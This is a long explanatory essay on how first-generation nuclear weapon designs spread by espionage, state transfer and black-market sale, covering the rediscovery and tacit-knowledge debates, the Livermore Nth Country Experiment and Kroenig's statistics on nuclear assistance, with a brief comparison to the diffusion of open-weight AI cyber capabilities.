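# How first-generation nuclear weapon designs spread by espionage, state transfer and black-market sale, and what this suggests about older AI capabilities

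## What a country needs besides a weapon design

A first-generation nuclear weapon is a fission bomb like those the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 and China tested in the 1960s. Its energy comes from splitting heavy atoms, and it lacks the thermonuclear stage that makes later weapons far more powerful. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and some of them used designs or technology from abroad. Soviet spies inside the wartime American bomb programme obtained its plutonium design. China gave Pakistan a design it had already tested. Until 2003 the Khan network, a ring of suppliers and middlemen around the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan, sold technology for making bomb material to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received weapon documents.

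Historians and arms-control analysts still disagree about how much the designs helped the countries that got them, partly because a bomb programme needs other things too, some of them much harder to get. A country that has everything else is close to a bomb once it receives a good design, but a country without fissile material may be no closer than it was before.

### The four needs

When a neutron hits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, giving off energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled for an instant. Very few materials can sustain this reaction. *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, a teaching page from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists uranium and plutonium as the usual ones, and only some forms of each split easily.

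The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), which reprints a passage from Carnegie's 1998 guide to proliferation, lists five steps for a state or group that wants a bomb: get a design, get the nuclear material, make or buy the other parts, check that everything works, and assemble a weapon it can deliver. Making the parts and assembling them require much the same workforce, so the steps amount to four needs: a design, fissile material, people who can make and assemble the parts, and confidence that the weapon will work.

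**A design** specifies a weapon's parts, what they are made of and how they work together. After scientists in Germany discovered fission in 1938, physicists elsewhere could see that a bomb was possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014), the only remaining secrets were the specifications, the materials and the inner workings. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 1998 that most states could draw a blueprint for an early bomb, and noted that some American college students had produced plausible ones from unclassified information. But it also said that a reliable weapon that an army would accept requires a technical team, special facilities and money. "Design" can therefore mean anything from a sketch that a physicist would find convincing to a full set of production drawings, and people who disagree about how much a design is worth are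 sometimes talking about different things.

**Fissile material** is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that any design needs to become a bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* defines it as material whose nuclei can be split by slow neutrons. Uranium-235, the useful form of uranium, makes up less than one percent of what miners dig up. A country must therefore enrich its uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in long cascades of centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extract it from the spent fuel.

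The Carnegie Endowment calls producing enriched uranium or plutonium the major technical barrier to a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who has funded nuclear security work for more than a decade, agrees in the magazine Asterisk that these materials are the limiting factor. Most of the difficulty is in building the plants. CFR Education points out that a country that can enrich uranium, even for power stations, can often produce enough for a weapon within months. Anyone who supplies a working enrichment plant has therefore supplied most of what is hard about making a bomb, even if the plant's stated purpose is civilian.

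**People** are the need that outsiders most easily overlook, because they are neither equipment nor documents. A bomb's non-nuclear parts include explosives and electronics that must work together with great precision, and someone has to make and assemble them. Much of the skill this takes is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work or by working beside someone who has done it, and which documents do not fully convey. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of Iraq, which worked on the non-nuclear parts for several years, suffered considerable setbacks, and had still not succeeded by the 1991 Gulf War. This is one badly disrupted case, but it shows that parts that look easy compared with enrichment can delay even a government-funded programme.

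**Confidence**, unlike the other requirements, adds nothing to the bomb itself. A government that means to rely on a weapon wants to know that it will go off. It can test the components separately, explode a complete device, or start from a tested design, meaning one that somebody has already exploded. That earlier explosion shows only that the design works when its original makers build it. Whether the copy works depends on the new holder's own metal, machining and assembly, which the earlier explosion didn't test.

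These needs also depend on one another. A plutonium design is of little direct use to a country whose plants produce only enriched uranium, and a skilled workshop can practice without fissile material but needs it to finish a weapon.

A country also needs a government that wants the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, but far fewer did. Robichaud's explanation, which he admits is simplified, is that most countries able to build the bomb weighed the drawbacks and decided against it. The Soviet Union, Pakistan and the Khan network's customers had taken at least some steps toward building one, so for them it makes sense to ask how much outside help sped them up, or whether they would have succeeded without it.

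### Three routes

Designs and equipment reached these countries by three routes, which differ in who gives, who receives, and whether the government whose programme holds the secret agrees.

In espionage, a person inside the owner's programme passes information to a foreign government without the owner's consent. In state transfer, the owner's government gives the design or other help to another government. In a black-market sale, private suppliers and middlemen sell technology to a foreign government, usually without the knowledge of the countries it came from. The Khan network mostly fits this last description, but Khan was himself a senior figure in Pakistan's programme, and people still dispute how much his government knew or approved.

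A government's consent matters because it affects what the recipient gets besides the design. A government that has decided to help can send engineers with the drawings, answer questions for years afterwards, and hand over material. A spy can send only what he can see or copy, and the scientists who receive it can't be sure the papers are complete or even genuine. A smuggler falls between the two. He has a commercial interest in satisfying the customer and may well offer training, but he can deliver only what he can obtain, and the customer has no recourse if something is wrong.

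| Years | Route | From and to | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1949 | Espionage | American bomb programme to the Soviet Union | The plutonium design, before the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 |
| Early 1980s | State transfer | China to Pakistan | A tested design, along with other help |
| 1980s to 2003 | Black-market sale | Khan network to Iran, North Korea and Libya | Centrifuge technology, and weapon documents for Libya |

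### The slowest task sets the date

How much time a ready-made design saves depends on what else the programme is waiting for. The slowest chain of tasks in a project, which project managers call the critical path, sets the finishing date, so speeding up other tasks does not end the project sooner.

Suppose a country starts work on its bomb design and its fissile material on the same day, and the bomb is ready once both are, ignoring assembly time. If, to use invented numbers, the material takes four years and the design takes three, the country finishes after four years. Stealing a complete design on the first day would save no time, because the country would still have to wait four years for the material. If the design would have taken six years instead, the same theft would save two years, because the country would finish after four years rather than six.

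If the design takes D years and the material takes M years, the programme finishes after max(D, M) years, the larger of the two. With a stolen design, D falls to zero and the programme takes M years. This saves D − M years if the design would have taken longer than the material, and no time otherwise.

Two kinds of help can save more time together than the sum of what each saves alone. Suppose a smuggler sells centrifuges to the invented country whose design takes six years and whose material takes four, cutting the time for the material to one year. The centrifuges alone save nothing, because the country still has to wait six years for its design. The stolen design alone saves two years. Together they cut the total from six years to one, saving five. It makes little sense to divide those five years between the design and the centrifuges, because each saves more time when the country also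 has the other. Something similar may be true of real programmes that received several kinds of help at once, which is a reason to be wary of any single figure for what "the design" contributed.

Operations researchers have built serious versions of this toy model. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown and colleagues (2009) modelled a country trying to finish its first small batch of fission weapons as fast as possible while an opponent with limited resources tries to delay it as long as possible. The country sees what the opponent does and rearranges its plans. In a related paper, *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*, the planner can also choose between alternative ways of reaching the same technical milestone, and can finish the project sooner by speeding up the critical tasks. In both papers, the critical path can change. Another task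 becomes the slowest when the original one is removed, and a country blocked from one route may take a somewhat longer one.

Real programmes also differ from the toy model in that their tasks are not independent. Metallurgists learn from a real design what shapes they will have to make, and a team may avoid pursuing an approach that fails. A stolen design can therefore shorten tasks other than design. It can also free scarce physicists to work on the reactor, which helps with the material even though the papers contain nothing about reactors. In these cases the simple formula underestimates the time saved. It can also overestimate the saving, because a government that distrusts stolen papers will have its own people check them, which takes time, so D never quite falls to zero. Some programmes will never finish because the country will never produce fissile material. M is then effectively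 infinite, and a stolen design does not help.

The question for each of the three transfers is which of the four needs it met and whether that need was the one holding the receiver back. People who disagree about how much leaked designs matter mostly accept the same list of needs, but they differ on which one was scarce in a given country at a given time.

Dates can help show whether the lack of a design was holding a country back. It probably wasn't if the country had a usable design years before it had the material, but it probably was if the material was ready first and the workshop stood idle. This evidence is only partial, because nobody can rerun the programme without the transfer and usually only the country that received the help has full records. For the Soviet Union, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that spying probably saved between six months and two years.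 That is a wide range for the best-studied of the three cases, and estimates for the other two are likely to be at least as uncertain.

### Why people now ask this about AI

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers set during training that anyone with access can copy as a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Releasing weights this way cannot be undone, because the developer has no way to recall the copies (UK AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

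Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that dangerous capabilities would tend to appear first in the models of the developers who spend most on computing, and would then spread as the cost of reaching the same level fell. A trailing capability is one that only the newest AI systems once had and that systems behind the newest now have too. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) reported that, by his count, several leading open-weight models were only roughly two to six months behind the best publicly available closed models at release.

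Cyberattack is the AI capability that worries governments most at present. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported strong abilities of the same kind in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its account deserves some caution. But Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks that model first among open-weight models for cyber ability and puts it six to seven months behind the closed ones. People who had no access to such a model in the spring can now download one. How much they gain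 depends on what else they lack, as it did for the governments that received bomb designs.

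## Two views of how much a weapon design is worth

The argument over what a bomb design is worth began in the late 1940s, before the American public knew that spies had taken one, and two views have lasted. According to the rediscovery view, good physicists anywhere can work out a design for themselves, so a government that keeps its own design secret delays other countries but can't stop them. According to the tacit-knowledge view, bomb-makers need drawings less than they need skill and organisation that no document carries. On either view, a leaked design is worth less than the popular idea of an atomic "secret" suggests, but the reasons are nearly opposite, and so are some of the predictions about what a country can do with a design once it has one.

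### The case that anyone can rediscover it

In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces the rediscovery view to scientists who resisted calls for more secrecy after the war. They argued that the bomb's only secret had been that it could work, and that everyone learned this from Hiroshima. Locking up documents cannot stop a foreign laboratory from running the same experiment and getting the same answer, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, three of the physicists behind the American bomb, among those who expected other countries to eventually build their own.

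The feasibility of a fission weapon was hard to establish. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how little interest the American armed services took in one at first. Vannevar Bush, who organised wartime research, set up three scientific committees on the question and asked President Roosevelt to back a large effort only after the third concluded that a bomb was possible within a reasonable time. A government that started after 1945 already knew that a bomb was possible. It also had some idea of what had worked, because Washington published an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, in 1945.

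Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman give a confident modern version of this view in their book *The Nuclear Express*. They claim that any well-industrialised society with the brains, the money and the will can get the bomb in less than three years from the start (quoted in McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*).

Wellerstein points out that the scientists' argument counts against secrecy only if the purpose of secrecy is to keep a monopoly forever. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime programme, wanted only to make the bomb slower and more expensive for others to build, and the expense might deter some of them altogether. On this view, a newcomer has to reinvent many techniques and much industrial know-how, and a written description of them would speed up the work. Groves could therefore accept that other countries would eventually build a bomb and still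 regard a leak as serious. The seriousness of a leak depends on how long rediscovery takes, which an American weapons laboratory tried to find out in 1964.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts used the term "Nth country problem" for the chance that an unknown number of additional countries would get the bomb. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began an experiment named after this problem. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has released the experiment's reports in the heavily censored form that the Department of Energy allowed.

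Livermore asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible weapon design. A few such weapons were supposed to be enough to give a small country real influence in foreign affairs. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they could read only unclassified literature and had to avoid any contact with secret information. A committee of staff oversaw the work and communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and anonymous weapon designers calculated the result and sent it back.

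The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but it lasted three. The physicists worked part-time, and the experiment took about three person-years. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967.

Nobody built the weapon, so experts had to judge whether the design would have worked. Dobson and Selden gave briefings at American agencies and laboratories until the summer of 1968, and learned whether they had succeeded only after the last one. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer who had edited the report, told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

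This is strong evidence that a few people can rediscover a first-generation design. Dobson later said that their big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that it could work, which is what the one-secret argument implies. The report's cost estimates also suggest that the design is cheap compared with the plutonium. A plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people.

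The result is less general than it sounds. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore hired selectively and he ranked these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discusses possible security leaks they found there and in the open literature. Censors removed the substance of that discussion, along with the bibliography and main conclusions, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped. A small country would also lack the anonymous designers, whose answers to the team drew on knowledge of how real bombs behaved.

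Frank himself did not believe that a country could get the bomb from a few sheets of paper. Introducing one of the briefings, he granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to transfer.

### What the drawings leave out

The fullest defence of Frank's position came almost thirty years later. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Later generations would still have the documents but would have to reinvent whatever the documents left out.

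Laboratory science has many such gaps. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, yet the people who managed to build one elsewhere had built one before. When Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

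MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same thing at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work whose difficulty the physicists had underestimated.

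The two researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs could not replace human judgment, and Dennis reports that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. This evidence applies more to modern weapons than to first-generation ones. In *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the 1995 argument, MacKenzie admits that these designers had worked mainly on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Some of their testimony was also part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. The need for such judgment is more open to dispute for simpler weapons.

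Attempts to copy the American bomb are more relevant. If written knowledge were enough, copying should be much faster than inventing. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, but still took four years to build the bomb, slightly longer than the American wartime programme. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, someone asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

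Britain had a better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual from memory, hoping to spare the country from repeating the work done there. The bomb still took five years. Planners in 1944 had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, with more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British design also differed from the original, partly because of worries about the safety of carrying the bomb in an aircraft.

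Both countries were building an industry to produce fissile material while they learned to make the bomb, so neither four years nor five measures how long it takes to turn a drawing into a weapon. Britain also had fewer resources for producing fissile material, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. Khariton's staffing and Britain's changes to the design are better evidence because they concern the weapon itself.

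Dennis also cites the early history of Livermore, where fissile material was not the obstacle. The laboratory opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's written records, yet its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed badly. Its designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures show that people who have read everything can still get a new design wrong, which is different from failing to reproduce an old one.

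MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a newcomer without these skills might still build a bomb. It knows from earlier programmes roughly how hard the job is, it can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work, and it may find a simpler route to a crude device. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop. He also points out that manufacturers can build a skill into a machine. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first depended in each laboratory on one unusually dexterous technician, but laboratories now buy equipment that does it. A government that can buy equipment with the necessary skills built in has less to relearn than the Soviet Union did, although MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq still needed time to learn to operate what it bought.

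### Why some programmes stall

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), starts from the fact that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than earlier ones. If getting a design were the only obstacle, they should have been faster, since they had more to read. According to a review of the book by McAllister and others, all seven countries that tried to get the bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had tried since 1970, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had succeeded, and the average time had risen to about seventeen years.

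Hymans blames management. A bomb project depends on scientists and engineers who take pride in their profession and have some control over their own work. In countries with strong institutions, rules and procedures protect these people from political leaders. A ruler who governs through personal power is more likely to interfere, and his experts lose the motivation to do the work well. Money and attention from the top don't solve this problem, and the attention can make it worse. Mark Hibbs, reviewing the book in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (2013), agrees that the way leaders organise a programme probably determines whether it produces a bomb.

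The theory has trouble explaining two important cases, the Soviet Union and China. Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviewed the book alongside McAllister and colleagues, notes that both had the kind of regime that should have failed, yet both succeeded. The Soviet project was the second most efficient in history. Hymans answers that Soviet leaders respected the autonomy of their bomb scientists. This answer preserves his claim about management but weakens the link between good management and the type of state.

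Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, objects to the account of Iraq. Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani instead blames the chief scientist's own authoritarian style, a shortage of technical staff and weak industry. He also asks why the same regime managed to build missiles and chemical weapons. His objections don't make people and organisation less important, but they do make it harder to predict which countries will have enough of either.

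Hymans's figures also measure whole programmes, which limits what they can show about designs. Iraq, for instance, had not produced enough fissile material for even one bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. A programme that stalls at that stage does not show whether its designers could have completed a working design.

### The record of first tests

Someone who holds the tacit-knowledge view can dismiss the Livermore experiment because it ended on paper. The natural reply is that real countries have since built what the three physicists only designed, and that every determined state with fissile material succeeded early. MacKenzie concedes that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, though some later ones failed, and that this counts against a strong version of his own argument. His approximate dates for the six countries that had openly tested by the mid-1990s are as follows.

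| Country | Work began | First test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

None of these countries made the fissile material and then found that its bomb would not explode, which supports the rediscovery view. The word "early" fits less well, because China and India took about twice as long as France or Britain, even though all four knew from the start that a bomb could work. Poorer industry and slow production of fissile material may explain much of that difference, so it doesn't establish the tacit knowledge view.

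The run of successful first tests is also less surprising than it looks, because a government chooses when to hold its first test and normally waits until its designers expect success. Programmes that get stuck never reach a first test, so they do not appear in the table. A bomb that works the first time may have taken years of relearning. Britain's team was still solving serious problems at the last moment.

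The reply also depends heavily on its conditions. A country that can run reactors and extract plutonium already employs metallurgists, engineers and competent managers, the people who matter on the tacit-knowledge view. Restricting the claim to countries "with fissile material" therefore excludes most countries that lack such people. "Determined" is also hard to define. Fuhrmann accepts that the programmes in France, India and Israel moved forward while leaders still had reservations. If a country counts as determined only once it has succeeded, no case could refute the claim.

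MacKenzie's list ends before Pakistan's first tests in 1998 and North Korea's in 2006. Kampani wrote in 2013 that North Korea had been "hugely unsuccessful" in building warheads that explode reliably. The later programmes, which worked in greater isolation, may not have matched the success of the early ones.

### What each view predicts

On the rediscovery view, a stolen design saves a country only the few person-years that good physicists would need to produce one, and this matters only if the rest of the program would otherwise have had to wait for it. The saving is also small on the tacit-knowledge view, because most of the work begins after the drawings arrive. The two views differ most on what the country does next and what other kinds of help it needs.

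| How the design arrives | Rediscovery view | Tacit-knowledge view |
|---|---|---|
| A spy steals it | Local physicists could have designed a bomb anyway, so the first test comes soon after the material is ready, with or without the papers | The receiver repeats most of the experiments, needs far more staff than it planned for, and may end up with something different from the original |
| A government gives it | The drawings add little, and gifts of fissile material or enrichment plants help much more | The drawings add little unless experienced people come with them to train the receiver's staff and answer questions |
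| A smuggler sells it | A customer with fissile material succeeds even without the papers, and a customer without it gets nowhere | A customer without skilled engineers and a working organisation stalls, even with the papers and the equipment |

Dennis applies the tacit-knowledge view to Pakistan and Libya. He thinks China's help did little to speed up Pakistan's bomb, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build one, and he doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what Khan offered.

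Neither set of predictions takes much account of confidence that a design will work. Dobson and Selden believed their untested design would work, but they had to wait for a weapons designer to confirm it. Khariton's team was already working on its own design when the papers from Fuchs arrived, but chose to copy the tested American one because that seemed safer. A copy may therefore be valuable to a government worried about failure, even if its physicists could have managed without it.

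If Groves is right that written accounts of the tricks of the trade speed up a newcomer, then workshop notes and test results should be worth more than a drawing of the finished weapon, because they record some of what the original makers learned by trial and error. The value of each transfer would then depend on which of these it included.

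## The view that outside suppliers decide who succeeds

The rediscovery and tacit-knowledge views both concern what a country's own scientists can do. Another view is that getting the bomb depends on whether outsiders are willing to help. In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) argued that countries that receive help from a more advanced nuclear state are much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He thought researchers should focus less on which countries want the bomb and more on which can produce it.

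He gives four reasons why outside help should matter. A supplier can hand over a working design, so the receiver doesn't have to develop one. It can send people who know how to run a plant, which saves much trial and error. Importing a plant can cost less than developing one, and some suppliers have charged little or nothing. Help also shortens the time other governments have to notice a programme and press for its end. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French tests. By the time American intelligence understood how far the programme had advanced, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

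### What counts as help

Kroenig defines sensitive nuclear assistance as help with designing and building weapons, the supply of significant quantities of weapon-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He excludes research and power reactors, scientific exchanges, uranium mining and missiles. He also excludes theft, because the help must come from a supplier state, so he counts the Soviet Union as unaided although it stole an American design. He included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it.

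Twelve countries received such help between 1945 and 2000. The last column gives the year of each country's first weapon.

| Country helped | First help | Supplier | What the help was for | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Plutonium, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Plutonium, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Plutonium | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Plutonium, enrichment, weapon design | About 1990 |
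| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Plutonium | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Plutonium | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Plutonium, enrichment | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Plutonium | None |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | Plutonium, enrichment | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Plutonium | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Plutonium, enrichment, weapon design | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Plutonium, enrichment | 2006 |

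Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Exporting the Bomb* makes the much stronger claim that nearly every nuclear-armed state had substantial outside help. That can be true only under a looser definition of assistance than the one in Kroenig's data.

Israel, Pakistan and Libya are the only countries on the list with a confirmed gift or sale of a weapon design. Israel and Pakistan built a bomb, but Libya did not. China built one without a design from its supplier, and North Korea may have done so too, although many people suspect that Pakistan gave it a design.

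### How large the effect is

To compare countries with and without help, Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method common in medicine for comparing how soon patients die under different treatments. Here the event is a country's first nuclear weapon. His data have one row per country per year, and the main version has 5,901 rows covering 156 countries. The model starts from a baseline risk h₀(t) that a country gets the bomb in year t, provided it hasn't already, and multiplies that risk according to the country's characteristics:

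h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁ is 1 if the country has ever received sensitive assistance and 0 if it hasn't. The other x's stand for wealth, industry, rivals, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade. Kroenig estimated b₁ at 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, a country with help has roughly eight times the risk of an otherwise similar country without it, an increase of 711 percent. The risk can still be small after that increase, and at most nine of those 5,901 rows record a first weapon.

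Industry made a bigger difference. A country that produced its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of a country below that threshold. Kroenig counts this as support for his general position, because industry is also part of a country's ability to build a bomb. But industrial capacity is domestic, so his figures don't support the stronger claim that outside suppliers decide who succeeds.

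The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range from about 2 to about 28 times the risk. Leaving out any one of China, Israel and Pakistan did not change the finding. Kroenig acknowledges in an endnote that it became statistically insignificant without any two of them, because that left only one country that had received help and built a bomb.

Other work on the spread of nuclear weapons has the same difficulty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that there have been so few new nuclear powers that reclassifying a few events can change a study's conclusions. Results also differ widely on civilian nuclear help, which Kroenig leaves out of his main variable. When Kroenig tested foreign help with reactors separately, the countries that received it were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. Fuhrmann, in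 *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that civilian cooperation makes countries more willing to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb. A report on research by Nicholas Miller, *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), describes the link between nuclear energy and weapons as overstated. These studies don't all measure the same thing, but they are similar enough that their disagreement is worrying.

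Even a more precise estimate would not show how much a weapon design helps a country, because Kroenig codes assistance only as yes or no. A country counts as a "yes" whether it received a complete set of weapon drawings or parts for an enrichment plant.

### Help or determination

Countries that look for help may be the ones most determined to get the bomb, in which case they would succeed more often even if the help were useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries are determined and half of them will succeed with or without help, while ten others are half-hearted and none will succeed. Eight of the determined countries and two of the half-hearted ones get help. Four of the ten countries with help then succeed, against one of the ten without it. Help appears to quadruple the chance of success even though it had no effect.

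Kroenig tried to deal with this problem in two ways. He first looked only at the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, which removed those with no interest in the bomb. The effect fell to a 338 percent increase, a little over four times the risk, with a 95 percent range that started barely above no effect. He then used matching, comparing aided countries with the unaided ones that most resembled them on factors such as income, industry, rivals and alliances. The estimate rose to about thirteen times the risk, and Kroenig concluded that the simpler analysis had, if anything, understated the effect.

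The first check is more persuasive, since a country with a programme has shown at least some determination. Matching can only balance what the researcher has measured, and none of Kroenig's variables measures how much a government was willing to give up. Robichaud recalls in Asterisk that Pakistan's former prime minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto spoke of eating grass or leaves to get the bomb. Another country with a similar income and an equally dangerous neighbour might not have been willing to give up nearly as much.

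Suppliers also choose whom to help. Many analysts assumed they did it for money, but Kroenig's 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb* argues that their motives are mainly strategic. A powerful state can threaten or invade weaker countries, and it loses some of that freedom when one of them gets the bomb. A weak state has less of that freedom to lose. Kroenig expects a state to help more readily if it is not much stronger than the receiver, if the two share an enemy, and if a superpower cannot easily pressure it. His 2009 article of the same name found no support in the data for economic explanations. He also thinks alliances restrain suppliers. Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* quotes a passage saying that states that rely on a superpower for protection are less likely to export sensitive technology.

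If Kroenig is right about suppliers' motives, the selection problem gets worse, because a government that wants its enemy's enemy to have the bomb has good reason to pick a partner that will build one.

### Smugglers as suppliers

Private traders can also supply a weapons programme. David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, argued in *Peddling Peril* (2010) that illicit suppliers let weak states attempt what they could not do alone. Braun and Chyba had warned in *Proliferation Rings* (2004) that countries such as Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could pass nuclear technology to one another and to new customers outside the established nuclear powers.

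Albright's claim is about what states attempt, so it is easier to defend than the claim that suppliers decide who succeeds. A government that would never have considered building an enrichment plant may start once someone offers to sell it the parts. Some governments also received offers they had not yet acted on. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's First Customers*, a page of documents that accompanies the book, includes papers on the Khan network's offer of nuclear weapon help to Iraq, which never built a bomb.

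Kroenig would count much of this trade as state help. He argues that Pakistan's transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea were official policy because heads of state and army chiefs supported them. If Khan was mostly acting for himself, those three countries belong in a different category from Israel, whose supplier was the French government.

### Help that slows a programme down

Alexander Montgomery doubts that outside help has the effect that either man describes. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), he reviewed the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and concluded that none had significantly cut its development time, because they lacked the tacit knowledge to use what they had bought. North Korea tested a bomb the following year, but it used plutonium, whereas the Khan network's centrifuges were for enriching uranium.

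In a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery explains how outside help can fail. A country has to get access to a technology, put it to use, fit it into its existing programme, and withstand other countries' efforts to undo its progress. A delivery of plans or parts completes only the first of these steps. The countries that ask for help are often the least able to use it, because a country with good engineers and industry has less reason to ask.

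His strongest example of help that does harm comes from Pakistan itself. Khan had taken centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. They were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan still dropped its own simpler project for them, and then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans. Scott Kemp, whom Montgomery cites, estimates that Pakistan's machine took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simpler one themselves. The comparison assumes that Pakistan could have matched that average despite its weak industry, which is hard to know. Even so, it shows that a stolen design can delay a programme. The toy model of the critical path leaves this out, because in that model a stolen design can at worst save no time.

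Kroenig and Montgomery are partly looking at different countries. Kroenig's result depends on China, Israel and Pakistan, whose suppliers sent experts or trained local staff. Montgomery's best evidence comes from stolen plans and the Khan network's sales, which came with much less expertise. Both could be right if, as the tacit-knowledge view predicts, help works when a government sends people with the equipment and often fails when it does not. Kroenig himself lists access to tacit knowledge among the benefits of help.

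Only four of the twelve countries on Kroenig's list have ever built a bomb, which is still a low success rate for an advantage that supposedly multiplies the risk by eight. His article cited an American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce weapons as early as 2009, but Iran is not among today's nine nuclear powers.

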